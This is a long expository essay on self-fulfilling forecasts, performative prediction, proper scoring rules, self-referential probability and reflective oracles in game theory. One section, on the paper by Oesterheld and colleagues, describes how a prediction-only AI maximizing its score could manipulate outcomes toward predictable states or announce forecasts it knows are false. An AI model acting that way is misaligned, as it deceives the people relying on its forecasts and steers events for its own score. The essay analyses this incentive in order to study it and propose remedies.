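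Votes come in whole numbers, so even Simon's electorate reacts to a forecast in steps. This is a fair objection to a literal reading of his proof, but it matters little in a large election, because if every step is small, some forecast will be wrong by no more than the size of one step.

Finding the correct forecast is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. A different level of trust gives a different fixed point. Continuity can also fail in a realistic model. Jordan (1980) studied markets under uncertainty in *On the predictability of economic events* and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it is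 based on a very narrow class of data.

One can also relax what "correct" means. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, and efficient, however the predictions influence events. He takes his standard from work on outcome indistinguishability, which counts predictions as accurate if a chosen set of statistical tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at the predicted probabilities. This is weaker than requiring each forecast to equal the probability it produces. For the event with a threshold at one half, a forecaster could toss a coin each time to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. The event would then happen about half the time, and anyone who rounded the forecasts to 0.5 would find no error. Perdomo adds that predictions that are accurate in this sense are often undesirable.

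### Several correct forecasts

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it will fail. He called such a forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a numerical version in which a newspaper publishes the probability $p$ of a bank run, and its readers react so that the true probability is

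$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three are correct forecasts, but 0.6 is less robust than the other two. If the newspaper publishes 0.5, the true probability is 0.476, and repeated corrections lead down to 0.1. If it publishes 0.7, the true probability is 0.718, and corrections lead up to 0.9. The forecast stays at the fixed point 0.6 only if it starts exactly there.

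Reflective consistency doesn't determine which of these three beliefs a reasoner should hold, because each is correct once the newspaper has published it. Evidence about the bank and its depositors can't decide either, since $f$ already takes it into account. Stability rules out 0.6 in practice, but leaves both 0.1, where the town stays calm, and 0.9, where it panics. The depositors would prefer 0.1, which is a practical reason to publish it but doesn't make it better supported. If the newspaper has been publishing 0.9 for weeks, that history may lead to 0.9 instead.

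### Choosing beliefs for their accuracy

A belief can affect its own truth even if no one announces it, as Ana's belief about her report did. Philosophers have used such cases to test epistemic decision theory, which evaluates credences (degrees of belief) as decision theory evaluates acts, but with accuracy as the only goal. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the credence in each proposition and the proposition's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false).

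Michael Caie argued in 2013 that accuracy can require incoherent credences, meaning credences that break the laws of probability. His example is a proposition $B$ that is true exactly when a certain person's credence in $B$ is below one half. This is like the event with no correct forecast, except that the belief is private. If she is coherent and has credence $x$ in $B$, her credence in "not $B$" is $1 - x$. If $x$ is at least one half, $B$ is false and her total inaccuracy is $2x^2$, which is at least 0.5. If $x$ is below one half, $B$ is true and her total inaccuracy is $2(1-x)^2$, which is more than 0.5. The lowest inaccuracy she can have with coherent credences is therefore 0.5, when $x$ is one half.

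Now suppose she has credence 0.5 in $B$ and credence 1 in "not $B$". These credences are incoherent, since they add up to 1.5. But $B$ is false, so her inaccuracy is $0.25 + 0 = 0.25$, half the coherent minimum. Caie took this as a reason to doubt that rational credences must always be coherent, since one of the main arguments for coherence appeals to accuracy.

Hilary Greaves, also in 2013, found cases where a person can become more accurate about some things by holding a false belief about another. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability $1 - q/2$, where $q$ is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. If she believes what she sees, each of the ten will come out with probability $1/2$, and her expected inaccuracy is $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$. If she becomes certain that there is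 no child in front of her, all ten will come out. She can then predict them perfectly, and her total inaccuracy is 1, all from the false belief. Causal and evidential versions of the theory both recommend the false belief, because her credence causes the children's behaviour. Almost everyone's intuition is that she should believe what she can plainly see.

Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein replied that this confuses a belief with the act of adopting it. On their view, an act is good if it improves the world, but epistemic rationality concerns how well a belief fits the world as it is. To evaluate Emily's beliefs, they would hold the state of the world fixed and ask which credences match it. The child is there in every case. Adopting the false belief may still be a clever act, like taking a pill to improve one's memory, but that does not make it a rational response to evidence.

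This gives the expected answer about Emily, and it gives Ana her fixed point of 0.4. It doesn't help Caie's believer, who now has no stable answer instead of a stable but incoherent one. Whatever credence she has in $B$, a different one would fit better if the world stayed fixed, but adopting it changes the world.

Jennifer Carr raised a related objection to the whole approach. The standard accuracy arguments for coherence compare credences across a fixed list of possible worlds and leave out any effect of the credences on which world is actual, but ordinary decision theory would count that effect. People who use ordinary decision rules can claim to be pursuing accuracy, but they lose the argument for coherence in cases like Caie's. The special rules preserve the argument, but anyone who uses them has to explain why ignoring a belief's effects on its own accuracy is a way of aiming at accuracy.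 Konek and Levinstein's account of fit is an attempt to explain this. I think it is the most natural explanation available, but it makes accuracy look less like a goal and more like a standard that a belief has to meet.

### Forecasters paid for accuracy

A paid forecaster faces the same choice between steering the world and fitting it. A scoring rule sets the forecaster's payment based on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if reporting $q$ maximizes the expected payment for a forecaster whose belief is $q$, and strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation. The Brier score, treated as a penalty, is strictly proper. But this guarantee assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, while most later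 work has left it unstated. Machine learning researchers call a prediction that influences its own outcome *performative*.

Suppose Ana's editor announces the probability $p$ that she will finish her report, and Ana believes him, so that her true chance is $0.2 + 0.5p$. The only correct forecast is 0.4, and its expected Brier penalty is $0.4 \times 0.36 + 0.6 \times 0.16 = 0.24$. If the editor announces 0 instead, Ana is discouraged and her chance drops to 0.2. His expected penalty is then 0.2, the lowest he can achieve. Although the Brier score is strictly proper, it gives him an incentive to announce a forecast that he knows is false.

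A reader of the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explained why. A forecaster gains points by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable, but a proper rule balances only the incentives for accuracy. A 20% chance is easier to predict than a 40% chance, so the editor gives up some accuracy to bring about the 20% chance.

The calculus for a yes-or-no event is short. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of someone who reports $p$ when the probability really is $p$. For any strictly proper rule, $G$ is strictly convex, which means that its graph curves upwards. Where $G$ is smooth, a forecaster who reports $p$ when the resulting probability is $f(p)$ expects

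$$G(p) + G'(p)\,(f(p) - p).$$

The slope of this expression is $G''(p)(f(p) - p) + G'(p)f'(p)$. At a fixed point, the first term is zero, so the slope is $G'(p)f'(p)$. Unless that is also zero, moving the forecast slightly in one direction raises the expected score. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if $G$ is at its minimum, which is at $p = 1/2$ for the Brier score.

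Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring report is usually not a fixed point, meaning a report that matches the probabilities it produces. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point strictly between the extremes, some reaction function has that point as its only fixed point but gives another report a better score. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then, excluding reports at the extremes, the best report is almost never a fixed point. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 random linear reaction functions. Under the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to Brier's, the best report was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced.

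For yes-or-no events, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as one likes if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. However, such a rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. A human forecaster might have to receive millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a narrower model of yes-or-no forecasts that includes audits.

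Oesterheld and colleagues were interested in AI systems that only make predictions, which some researchers have proposed as a safer design than systems that pursue their own goals. A system trained to maximize its score could still have an incentive to push events towards whatever is easiest to predict. In the bank example, the correct forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier penalty of 0.09, against 0.24 for 0.6. The system therefore scores better when the town is more predictable, regardless of whether the bank survives.

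Their remedy is to change what the forecaster optimizes. The forecaster should choose the best report for the current outcome probabilities, treating them as fixed, and then repeat the process with the probabilities that result from that report. A report that this procedure leaves unchanged is *performatively stable*, and under a strictly proper rule the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. This is close to Konek and Levinstein's advice about beliefs. Several ordinary learning methods behave this way under suitable conditions, as do prediction markets in which each trader is small. If there are several fixed points, the one reached depends on the starting position and other incidental factors, so the town may still have a bank run even though the forecaster is honest.

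### A probability that refers to itself

Caie's proposition $B$ resembles the liar sentence, with "my credence is below one half" in place of "not true". In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a coherent reasoner can assign a credence to such a sentence, as long as its knowledge of its own credences is very slightly imprecise. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem about truth.

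Christiano and his co-authors start with a theory $T$, such as standard set theory, and a function $\mathbb{P}$ that gives each sentence a probability. They require $\mathbb{P}$ to be coherent, which means that one can assign weights to possible models of the language so that $\mathbb{P}(\varphi)$ is the total weight of the models where $\varphi$ is true. Contradictions then get probability 0 and logical truths get 1. They also require $\mathbb{P}$ to give probability 1 to everything in $T$. They then add a symbol $P$ to the language, intended to stand for $\mathbb{P}$, so that sentences can describe their own probabilities.

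So far, the symbol $P$ need not match the function $\mathbb{P}$. Nate Soares explains in *Walkthrough of definability of truth* that a coherent function could give probability 1 to both $\varphi$ and the claim that $P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)$ is not 1. Requiring $\mathbb{P}$ to give probability 1 to $P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) = c$ whenever $\mathbb{P}(\varphi) = c$ would prevent this, but no coherent function can meet that requirement. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence $G$ equivalent to $P(\ulcorner G \urcorner) < 1$. If $\mathbb{P}(G) = 1$, then $\mathbb{P}$ must give probability 1 to $P(\ulcorner G \urcorner) = 1$, which implies that $G$ is false, so $\mathbb{P}(G) = 0$, contradicting the assumption. If $\mathbb{P}(G) < 1$, then $\mathbb{P}$ must give probability 1 to $P(\ulcorner G \urcorner) < 1$, which is equivalent to $G$, so $\mathbb{P}(G) = 1$, again a contradiction.

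The authors weakened the demand to the following schema, for all sentences $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{if } a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } \mathbb{P}\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1.$$

This is their reflection principle, which is distinct from Bas van Fraassen's principle of the same name about trust in one's future credences. The reasoner can place each of its own probabilities inside an arbitrarily narrow interval, but it need not know the exact value because the inequalities are strict.

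Let $G$ be a sentence equivalent to $P(\ulcorner G \urcorner) < p$, meaning that the probability of $G$ is below $p$, where $p$ is a rational number between 0 and 1. If $\mathbb{P}(G)$ were above $p$, the reasoner would be certain of that and therefore certain that $G$ was false, so $\mathbb{P}(G)$ would be 0. If $\mathbb{P}(G)$ were below $p$, the reasoner would be certain of that and therefore certain that $G$ was true, so $\mathbb{P}(G)$ would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $\mathbb{P}(G) = p$.

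This value would also fail under exact self-knowledge, because the reasoner would be certain that its probability was not below $p$. Under the weaker schema, it is certain only that its probability is extremely close to $p$. For $p = 0.3$, it gives probability 0.3 to its probability being infinitesimally below 0.3, and probability 0.7 to its being exactly 0.3 or infinitesimally above. The sentence therefore has probability 0.3, and the reasoner is coherent. These infinitesimal differences are smaller than every positive rational number and exist only in nonstandard models of the theory.

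### From Brouwer to Kakutani

This deals with one sentence at a time, but a reasoner needs a function that works for all of them together. Brouwer's theorem doesn't supply one directly, because many functions may satisfy the conditions that describe a given function. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to maps that send each point to a set of points. In its basic form, the map must take each point of a closed, bounded and convex set to a nonempty convex subset, and its graph must be closed, so that the limit of points on the graph is also on the graph. The theorem then guarantees that some point belongs to its own image.

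The event that happens exactly when its forecast is below one half shows the difference. Its reaction is 1 below one half and 0 from one half upwards, so no forecast matches its outcome and there is no fixed point. If we allow every value from 0 to 1 at exactly one half, a vertical line joins the two pieces of the graph, and the point where forecast and outcome are both one half becomes a fixed point. In the logical setting, those intermediate values are possible because the reasoner is uncertain which side of one half its forecast is on.

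In the full proof, the points are the coherent functions that give $T$ probability 1. For each such function $\mathbb{Q}$, collect all the true statements of the form "$\mathbb{Q}(\varphi)$ lies between $a$ and $b$", written with the symbol $P$. The map sends $\mathbb{Q}$ to the set of functions that are certain of every statement in this collection. The proof then has to check Kakutani's conditions:

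- The set is nonempty. Take a model of $T$ and interpret the symbol $P$ as $\mathbb{Q}$, which makes all the statements true.
- The set is convex, because an average of two functions that are certain of a statement is also certain of it.
- The graph is closed. If a sequence of functions approaches $\mathbb{Q}$, its values eventually enter any open interval around $\mathbb{Q}(\varphi)$, so functions certain of the matching statements have a limit that is certain of them too.

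The last condition depends on the strict inequalities, and would fail if the statements gave exact values. The space of functions has infinitely many dimensions, one for each sentence, so the proof uses a version of Kakutani's theorem that covers such spaces. The theorem yields a function that belongs to its own image and so satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence. Work on reflective oracles applies a similar argument to programs that make queries about each other.

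### What the construction lacks

The proof shows that a suitable $\mathbb{P}$ exists but doesn't show how to compute it. No proof could, because, as MIRI notes in discussing logical uncertainty, no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. Like the ideal Bayesian, the reasoner is logically omniscient, which an embedded agent can't be. Logical inductors, which are computable, have to handle liar-like sentences while their beliefs are still changing.

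The function is also not unique. Consider a sentence equivalent to "my probability is above one half". The reasoner can give it probability 1 and be certain that it is true, or give it probability 0 and be certain that it is false. Both values satisfy the reflection principle, just as calm and panic both satisfied the bank's reaction function. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) grew out of an attempt to analyse such sentences with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. The original theorem does settle the corresponding sentence about proof, Henkin's sentence, which is always provable.

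The most serious gap for reflective consistency is that the reasoner satisfies the reflection principle but can't endorse it. If $\mathbb{P}$ gives probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys its own reflection principle, a contradiction follows. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* strengthens this result. A function can be certain of its own coherence while obeying the principle as stated outside its own language, but it can't give positive probability to both being coherent and obeying a version of the principle stated within that language. Similarly, Peano Arithmetic is sound but can't prove its own soundness.

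Later work partly avoided this problem by using expected values instead of probabilities. A system's estimates of its own expectation of a quantity may then be too high in some models and too low in others, as long as the errors average out. For some choices of quantities, a system can satisfy this looser principle and be certain that it does.

Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences are neither true nor false, so that a problematic sentence can have a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The principle that an agent knows its own probabilities then survives if it is stated with a truth predicate. But some ordinary laws of probability fail, and even "$\lambda$ or not $\lambda$" need not have probability 1 when $\lambda$ is a liar sentence. Christiano and his co-authors keep those laws by giving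 up exact self-knowledge. Caie's believer knows her credence exactly but is not coherent.

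## Reflective oracles and agents that predict each other

Holmes and Moriarty could only guess at each other's plans, but computer programs could apparently do better, because one program can read another's code and run it. Suppose two programs, Match and Differ, play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails. Match wins a dollar if they show the same side, and Differ wins it if they don't. Each program can contain the other's code as well as its own, by a version of the quine trick.

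If Match and Differ each predict the other by running its code, Match runs Differ, which runs Match, and so on forever, so neither program ever shows a coin. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this regress to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by reasoning about what the opponent thinks he will think.

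Better prediction would not help, because the programs would then be in the same position as Holmes and Moriarty. Both programs are deterministic, so each makes a definite choice, but whichever was going to lose would predict this and choose differently. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, add that even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program halts, is not enough. A program with one can predict ordinary programs, but in general it can't predict other programs that have it.

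Game theorists usually solve matching pennies with a mixed strategy in which each player shows heads with probability one half. This is a Nash equilibrium, since each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. But the solution starts from a list of the players, treating them as a special kind of object, while an embedded agent has to find the other players among the rocks and clouds in its environment. The solution also doesn't explain why anyone would come to play the equilibrium. If an opponent at rock, paper, scissors has mostly played rock, it seems sensible to play paper rather than randomize.

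### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave conditions under which players learn to play an equilibrium. The players repeat the same game forever, and each knows their own payoffs and sees everyone's actions. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to the updated beliefs. If every player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others really use, then with probability 1 their play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy.

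The condition is hard to meet because the others are also playing best responses to their own beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies such that, if a player believes everyone else's strategy comes from the class, the class also contains a best response to that belief.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some round $t$, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes the strategy that never defects first. Once anyone has defected, both players expect defection forever, so defecting is the best response. Before that, the best plan is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect first. This plan is in the class, whatever the prior.

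Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the example fails if one adds tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, to the class of strategies. A player who has defected might now want to cooperate again, in case the opponent is playing tit for tat and will cooperate in return, but no strategy in the class defects first and then returns to cooperation.

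Much larger classes fail for other reasons. There are uncountably many possible strategies, so no prior can give all of them positive probability. A prior can cover all the computable strategies, since there are only countably many, but a best response to such a prior is generally not computable and so falls outside the class. AIXI is missing from its own list of possible worlds for the same reason.

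### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that some natural requirements conflict. His results cover repeated games like matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and it is a disadvantage to have to commit to a definite action first. As Wyeth and colleagues summarize them, no class of strategies can meet all four of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
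- The class stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Roughly speaking, if Match learns to predict a deterministic Differ, Match wins every round, so Differ was not playing a good response.

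Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 by adding a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. A rational player randomizes only if two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs, which now has probability zero, so the players don't randomize. If they also learned to predict each other, one of them would know the other's next move and fail to exploit it. With probability 1, they neither learn to predict each other nor converge to an equilibrium.

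### What a reflective oracle must answer

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query while they run. Each query has the form "Does program $T$ output 1 on input $x$ with probability above $p$?", where $p$ is a rational number between 0 and 1. $T$ may toss coins and may query the same oracle. The oracle always answers yes or no, but its answer may be random, drawn independently each time.

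Let $P_1$ be the probability that $T$ outputs 1 when it runs with the oracle, and $P_0$ the probability that it outputs 0. These can add up to less than 1, because $T$ may run forever. In Leike and colleagues' definition, the oracle is reflective if it obeys two rules for every query:

- If $P_1 > p$, it answers yes with certainty.
- If $P_0 > 1 - p$, it answers no with certainty.

In all other cases it may answer yes, answer no, or randomize between them with any probabilities. For example, suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and never halts with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes if $p$ is below 0.5 and no if $p$ is above 0.7, but it is free to answer either way if $p$ is from 0.5 to 0.7. If $T$ always halts with 0 or 1, then $P_0 = 1 - P_1$, and the oracle is free only when $p$ is exactly $P_1$.

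Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter version, which requires a single cutoff $q$ for each program and input, with $P_1 \le q \le 1 - P_0$. The oracle answers yes whenever $p < q$ and no whenever $p > q$, so it can randomize only when $p = q$. In effect, the oracle treats a program that might not halt as one that outputs 1 with probability $q$. Another program can find $q$ by querying the oracle at one half, then at one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten queries locate $q$ to within about a thousandth, without running $T$.

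The oracle is less powerful than it seems. If a program never halts, its cutoff can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the oracle's answers need not reveal that the program never halts. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can solve the halting problem whichever reflective oracle it is given.

### A program that does the opposite

The obvious problem for such an oracle is a program that queries it about the program's own output and then does the opposite of the answer. Suppose $T$ queries the oracle on whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

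Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - r$ and 0 with probability $r$.

- If $r > \tfrac12$, then $P_0 > \tfrac12$, so the oracle must answer no with certainty. This makes $r = 0$, which is a contradiction.
- If $r < \tfrac12$, then $P_1 > \tfrac12$, so the oracle must answer yes with certainty. This makes $r = 1$, which is also a contradiction.
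- If $r = \tfrac12$, then $P_1 = P_0 = \tfrac12$. Neither rule applies, so the oracle is free to answer at random.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query by a fair coin toss. If $T$ queried the oracle about 0.3 instead of one half, the same argument would give $r = 0.7$, and $T$ would output 1 with probability 0.3. The probabilistic truth predicate also gave the sentence "my probability is below 0.3" a probability of 0.3. The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction, as the reasoner's slightly imprecise knowledge of its own probabilities did for the truth predicate.

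### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle has to be right about programs whose behaviour depends on its own answers, so it isn't obvious that one exists. The general proof applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to tables that list a probability of answering yes for every query and an output probability for every program. Given any such table, the rules determine a set of acceptable tables. Where $p$ equals a program's listed probability, any probability of answering yes is acceptable, which fills the gap between no and yes as the theorem requires. The theorem then implies that some table belongs to its own set of acceptable tables, and that table describes a reflective oracle.

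For a suitable finite set of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof that turns the queries into a game. Each query gets a player with two actions. The payoff for action 1 is the probability that the program outputs 1, and the payoff for action 0 is $p$. The player therefore prefers action 1 exactly when the oracle should answer yes, and is willing to randomize exactly when the two payoffs are equal. Nash's theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium, and the players' mixing probabilities in that equilibrium are the oracle's answers. A program may make the same query several times and need independent answers, so the game includes extra players, and a variant of matching pennies forces them to copy the original player's probabilities.

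### From answers to equilibria

To use the oracle, Match and Differ follow causal decision theory. For each of them, let $u_H$ and $u_T$ be the expected payoffs of showing heads and tails, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each player has a helper program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_H - u_T + 1}{2}.$$

The probability that $E$ outputs 1 is above one half exactly when heads is better. The player asks the oracle whether it is above one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes. $E$ contains the opponent's program, which refers to the opponent's helper, but this doesn't cause an infinite loop because each player makes a single query and then stops.

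Suppose Match shows heads with probability $a$ and Differ with probability $b$. Match wins with probability $b$ if it shows heads and $1 - b$ if it shows tails, so its helper outputs 1 with probability $b$. Similarly, Differ's helper outputs 1 with probability $1 - a$. If $b$ were above one half, the oracle's answer would make Match show heads, so $a$ would be 1. Differ's helper would then never output 1, so $b$ would be 0, a contradiction. If $b$ were below one half, $a$ would be 0 and $b$ would be 1, also a contradiction. So $b$ is one half, and similar reasoning gives $a = \tfrac12$.

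Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any finite game with rational payoffs, the agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their queries reflectively. Each player's program queries the oracle about which action is better, and when both are equally good, the randomness in the choice comes from the oracle rather than the program. Neither program needs a list of the players, because the helper program describes the opponent as part of the world.

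### Solving the problem in 2016

That result covers a single round between agents who know each other's code. An agent that learns needs a prior, and in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2015), Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor explained why the usual one doesn't work. Solomonoff's method needs a halting oracle to avoid getting stuck on hypotheses that loop forever, but a halting oracle can't handle hypotheses that use one themselves. They proposed giving the predictor and all its hypotheses the same reflective oracle instead.

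Leike and colleagues used this idea to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class contains every environment that some program with access to a fixed reflective oracle can generate, including every computable environment. If a program might not halt, the oracle assigns the missing probability, so every program describes a complete environment. They prove that a Bayesian mixture of all the environments is itself in the class, and that for any environment in the class, a program with the oracle can act optimally by comparing the values of its actions in the same way as Match and Differ. A Bayesian agent that plans over the whole class is therefore also a program with the oracle. Worlds that contain such agents are in the class, and each agent gives them positive prior probability.

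Unlike AIXI, the reflective version can thus hold a recursive hypothesis about a world that includes agents exactly like it. It is still partly dualistic, though, because its actions enter the environment as inputs from outside, and nothing in the environment can damage or rewrite the program that chooses them.

Leike and colleagues also showed how to approximate a reflective oracle. Their algorithm builds a list of answers in stages. At stage $k$, it has answers to the first $k$ queries, as multiples of $2^{-k}$, and checks them by running the programs for $k$ steps. If the answers pass, it extends and refines the list. If no extension passes, it goes back to an earlier stage and tries a different list. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every answer converges. The oracle is therefore limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that approach the right answer but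 can't determine when they are close.

Agents with a grain of truth can still play badly if they don't know which game they are in. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, Match repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Differ always shows heads. Match wins two thirds of the rounds, and either agent could win every round by changing its strategy. But each has a dogmatic prior, which assigns a very high probability to never receiving reward again if it deviates. Keeping its strategy is therefore optimal by each agent's own beliefs, and neither discovers its mistake.

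Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, then updates its beliefs and picks again. The random choices make it explore enough to overcome a bad prior. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents in a computable game do this, then for any ε > 0, the probability that each agent's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The agents need not know the rules or even that other agents exist. However, they learn only about situations that arise, so their strategies may still be bad for situations they never reach.

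### What the later paper repaired

Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the 2016 authors, released a paper in 2025 that Wyeth discusses in the forum post *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*. Much of it fills in definitions and algorithms that the 2016 paper left implicit. A more serious gap was that the 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem followed immediately for Bayesian players, without constructing the class of strategies that the theorem requires. It also wrongly required all players to know that the others were Bayesian.

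Wyeth and colleagues construct the class and a strategy in it. For each member of the class, this strategy assigns every possible history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the member assigns it. A player who uses this strategy as a prior for each opponent has a grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to any known, computable, infinitely repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the present round end up playing heads about half the time, even though Bayesian decision theory doesn't require them to randomize.

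The class avoids the impossibility results by violating Nachbar's third condition. Given a list of all the programs, a strategy can ask the oracle in round $t$ what the $t$-th program would do, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so this strategy is certain to differ from it in at least one round.

Foster and Young's result doesn't apply because it adds arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs, and almost all real numbers are uncomputable. The new theorem covers only computable payoffs. For those, Wyeth and colleagues argue, the oracle has enough control over non-halting programs to make the expected values of two actions exactly equal. This validly avoids the earlier result, but it depends on exact ties, which Foster and Young had good reason to think unlikely in practice.

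Three smaller changes affect anyone using the results. The new oracle handles any finite set of symbols, with separate types for actions and observations, while the old one handled only 0 and 1. Thompson sampling now requires prior weights that add up to exactly 1. The usual weights, based on program length, add up to less, so the agent might fail to pick any environment. The paper also applies the oracle to Self-AIXI, a 2023 proposal for an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. The original argument for Self-AIXI depended on the agent's actual policy being among those it considered possible, and a reflective oracle provides a class of policies for which this is true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also uses reflective oracles in a theory of agents that learn alongside one another.

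The published erratum removes the words "with O-access" from the proof of a theorem about sampling from probabilities that a program can approximate from below. The theorem doesn't involve the oracle, and its proof works without the phrase.

### Learning a rule that covers only some of the data

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, found a use for the class outside games. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn even this repetition. Their counterexample uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd-numbered bits.

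The reflective predictor always learns the rule. One hypothesis in its class is certain of the repeated bit at even positions and copies the predictor's own forecast at odd positions. This recursive hypothesis belongs to the class because programs with the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts. The predictor must therefore give the whole sequence at least $2^{-c}$ times the probability that this hypothesis gives it, where $c$ is roughly the length in bits of the hypothesis's description. The forecasts for odd bits are identical and cancel out, so the product of the predictor's probabilities for the even bits never falls below $2^{-c}$. Its forecasts for the even bits must therefore approach certainty. If $c$ is 20, for example, it can give a correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times.

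Similar arguments apply to rules that only bound a probability, and they also show that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it kept giving forecasts near 70% for events that happened 80% of the time, a hypothesis that copied those forecasts but raised them slightly would beat it by an unlimited amount, which no hypothesis in the class can do.

An older method shares part of this advantage. Lattimore and his co-authors proved that a normalized version of Solomonoff's predictor, whose probabilities for 0 and 1 always add to 1, also learns deterministic rules like the one about even bits. They left open whether it learns rules that give probabilities. Kusum answers that question for the reflective predictor but not for theirs.

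### Which oracle?

More than one oracle can satisfy the definition of a reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each gets 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. If each uses a helper program like Match's, each asks the oracle whether the other keeps left with probability above one half. One reflective oracle always answers yes, and both drivers keep left. Another always answers no, and both keep right. A third answers at random, and they crash half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. The bank example likewise had two stable forecasts, one calm and one panicked, and the mathematics didn't determine which would occur.

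The choice of oracle also affects what an agent can believe. An oracle can assign any output probabilities to a program that never halts. Wyeth and colleagues note that, as a result, any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, though no single oracle makes all of them computable. So two agents with different oracles can have different lists of possible worlds. Both lists include every computable distribution, but each may omit the strategies of an agent that uses the other oracle.

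All the convergence results assume the players share one oracle. If one driver's oracle favours the left and the other's favours the right, each will be wrongly sure of what the other will do, and they will crash. Over many meetings they could learn, since "always keep right" is a computable strategy, but the theorems don't guarantee this for more complicated behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues admit the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It is easier to defend for one agent predicting itself, because that agent can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about its environment.

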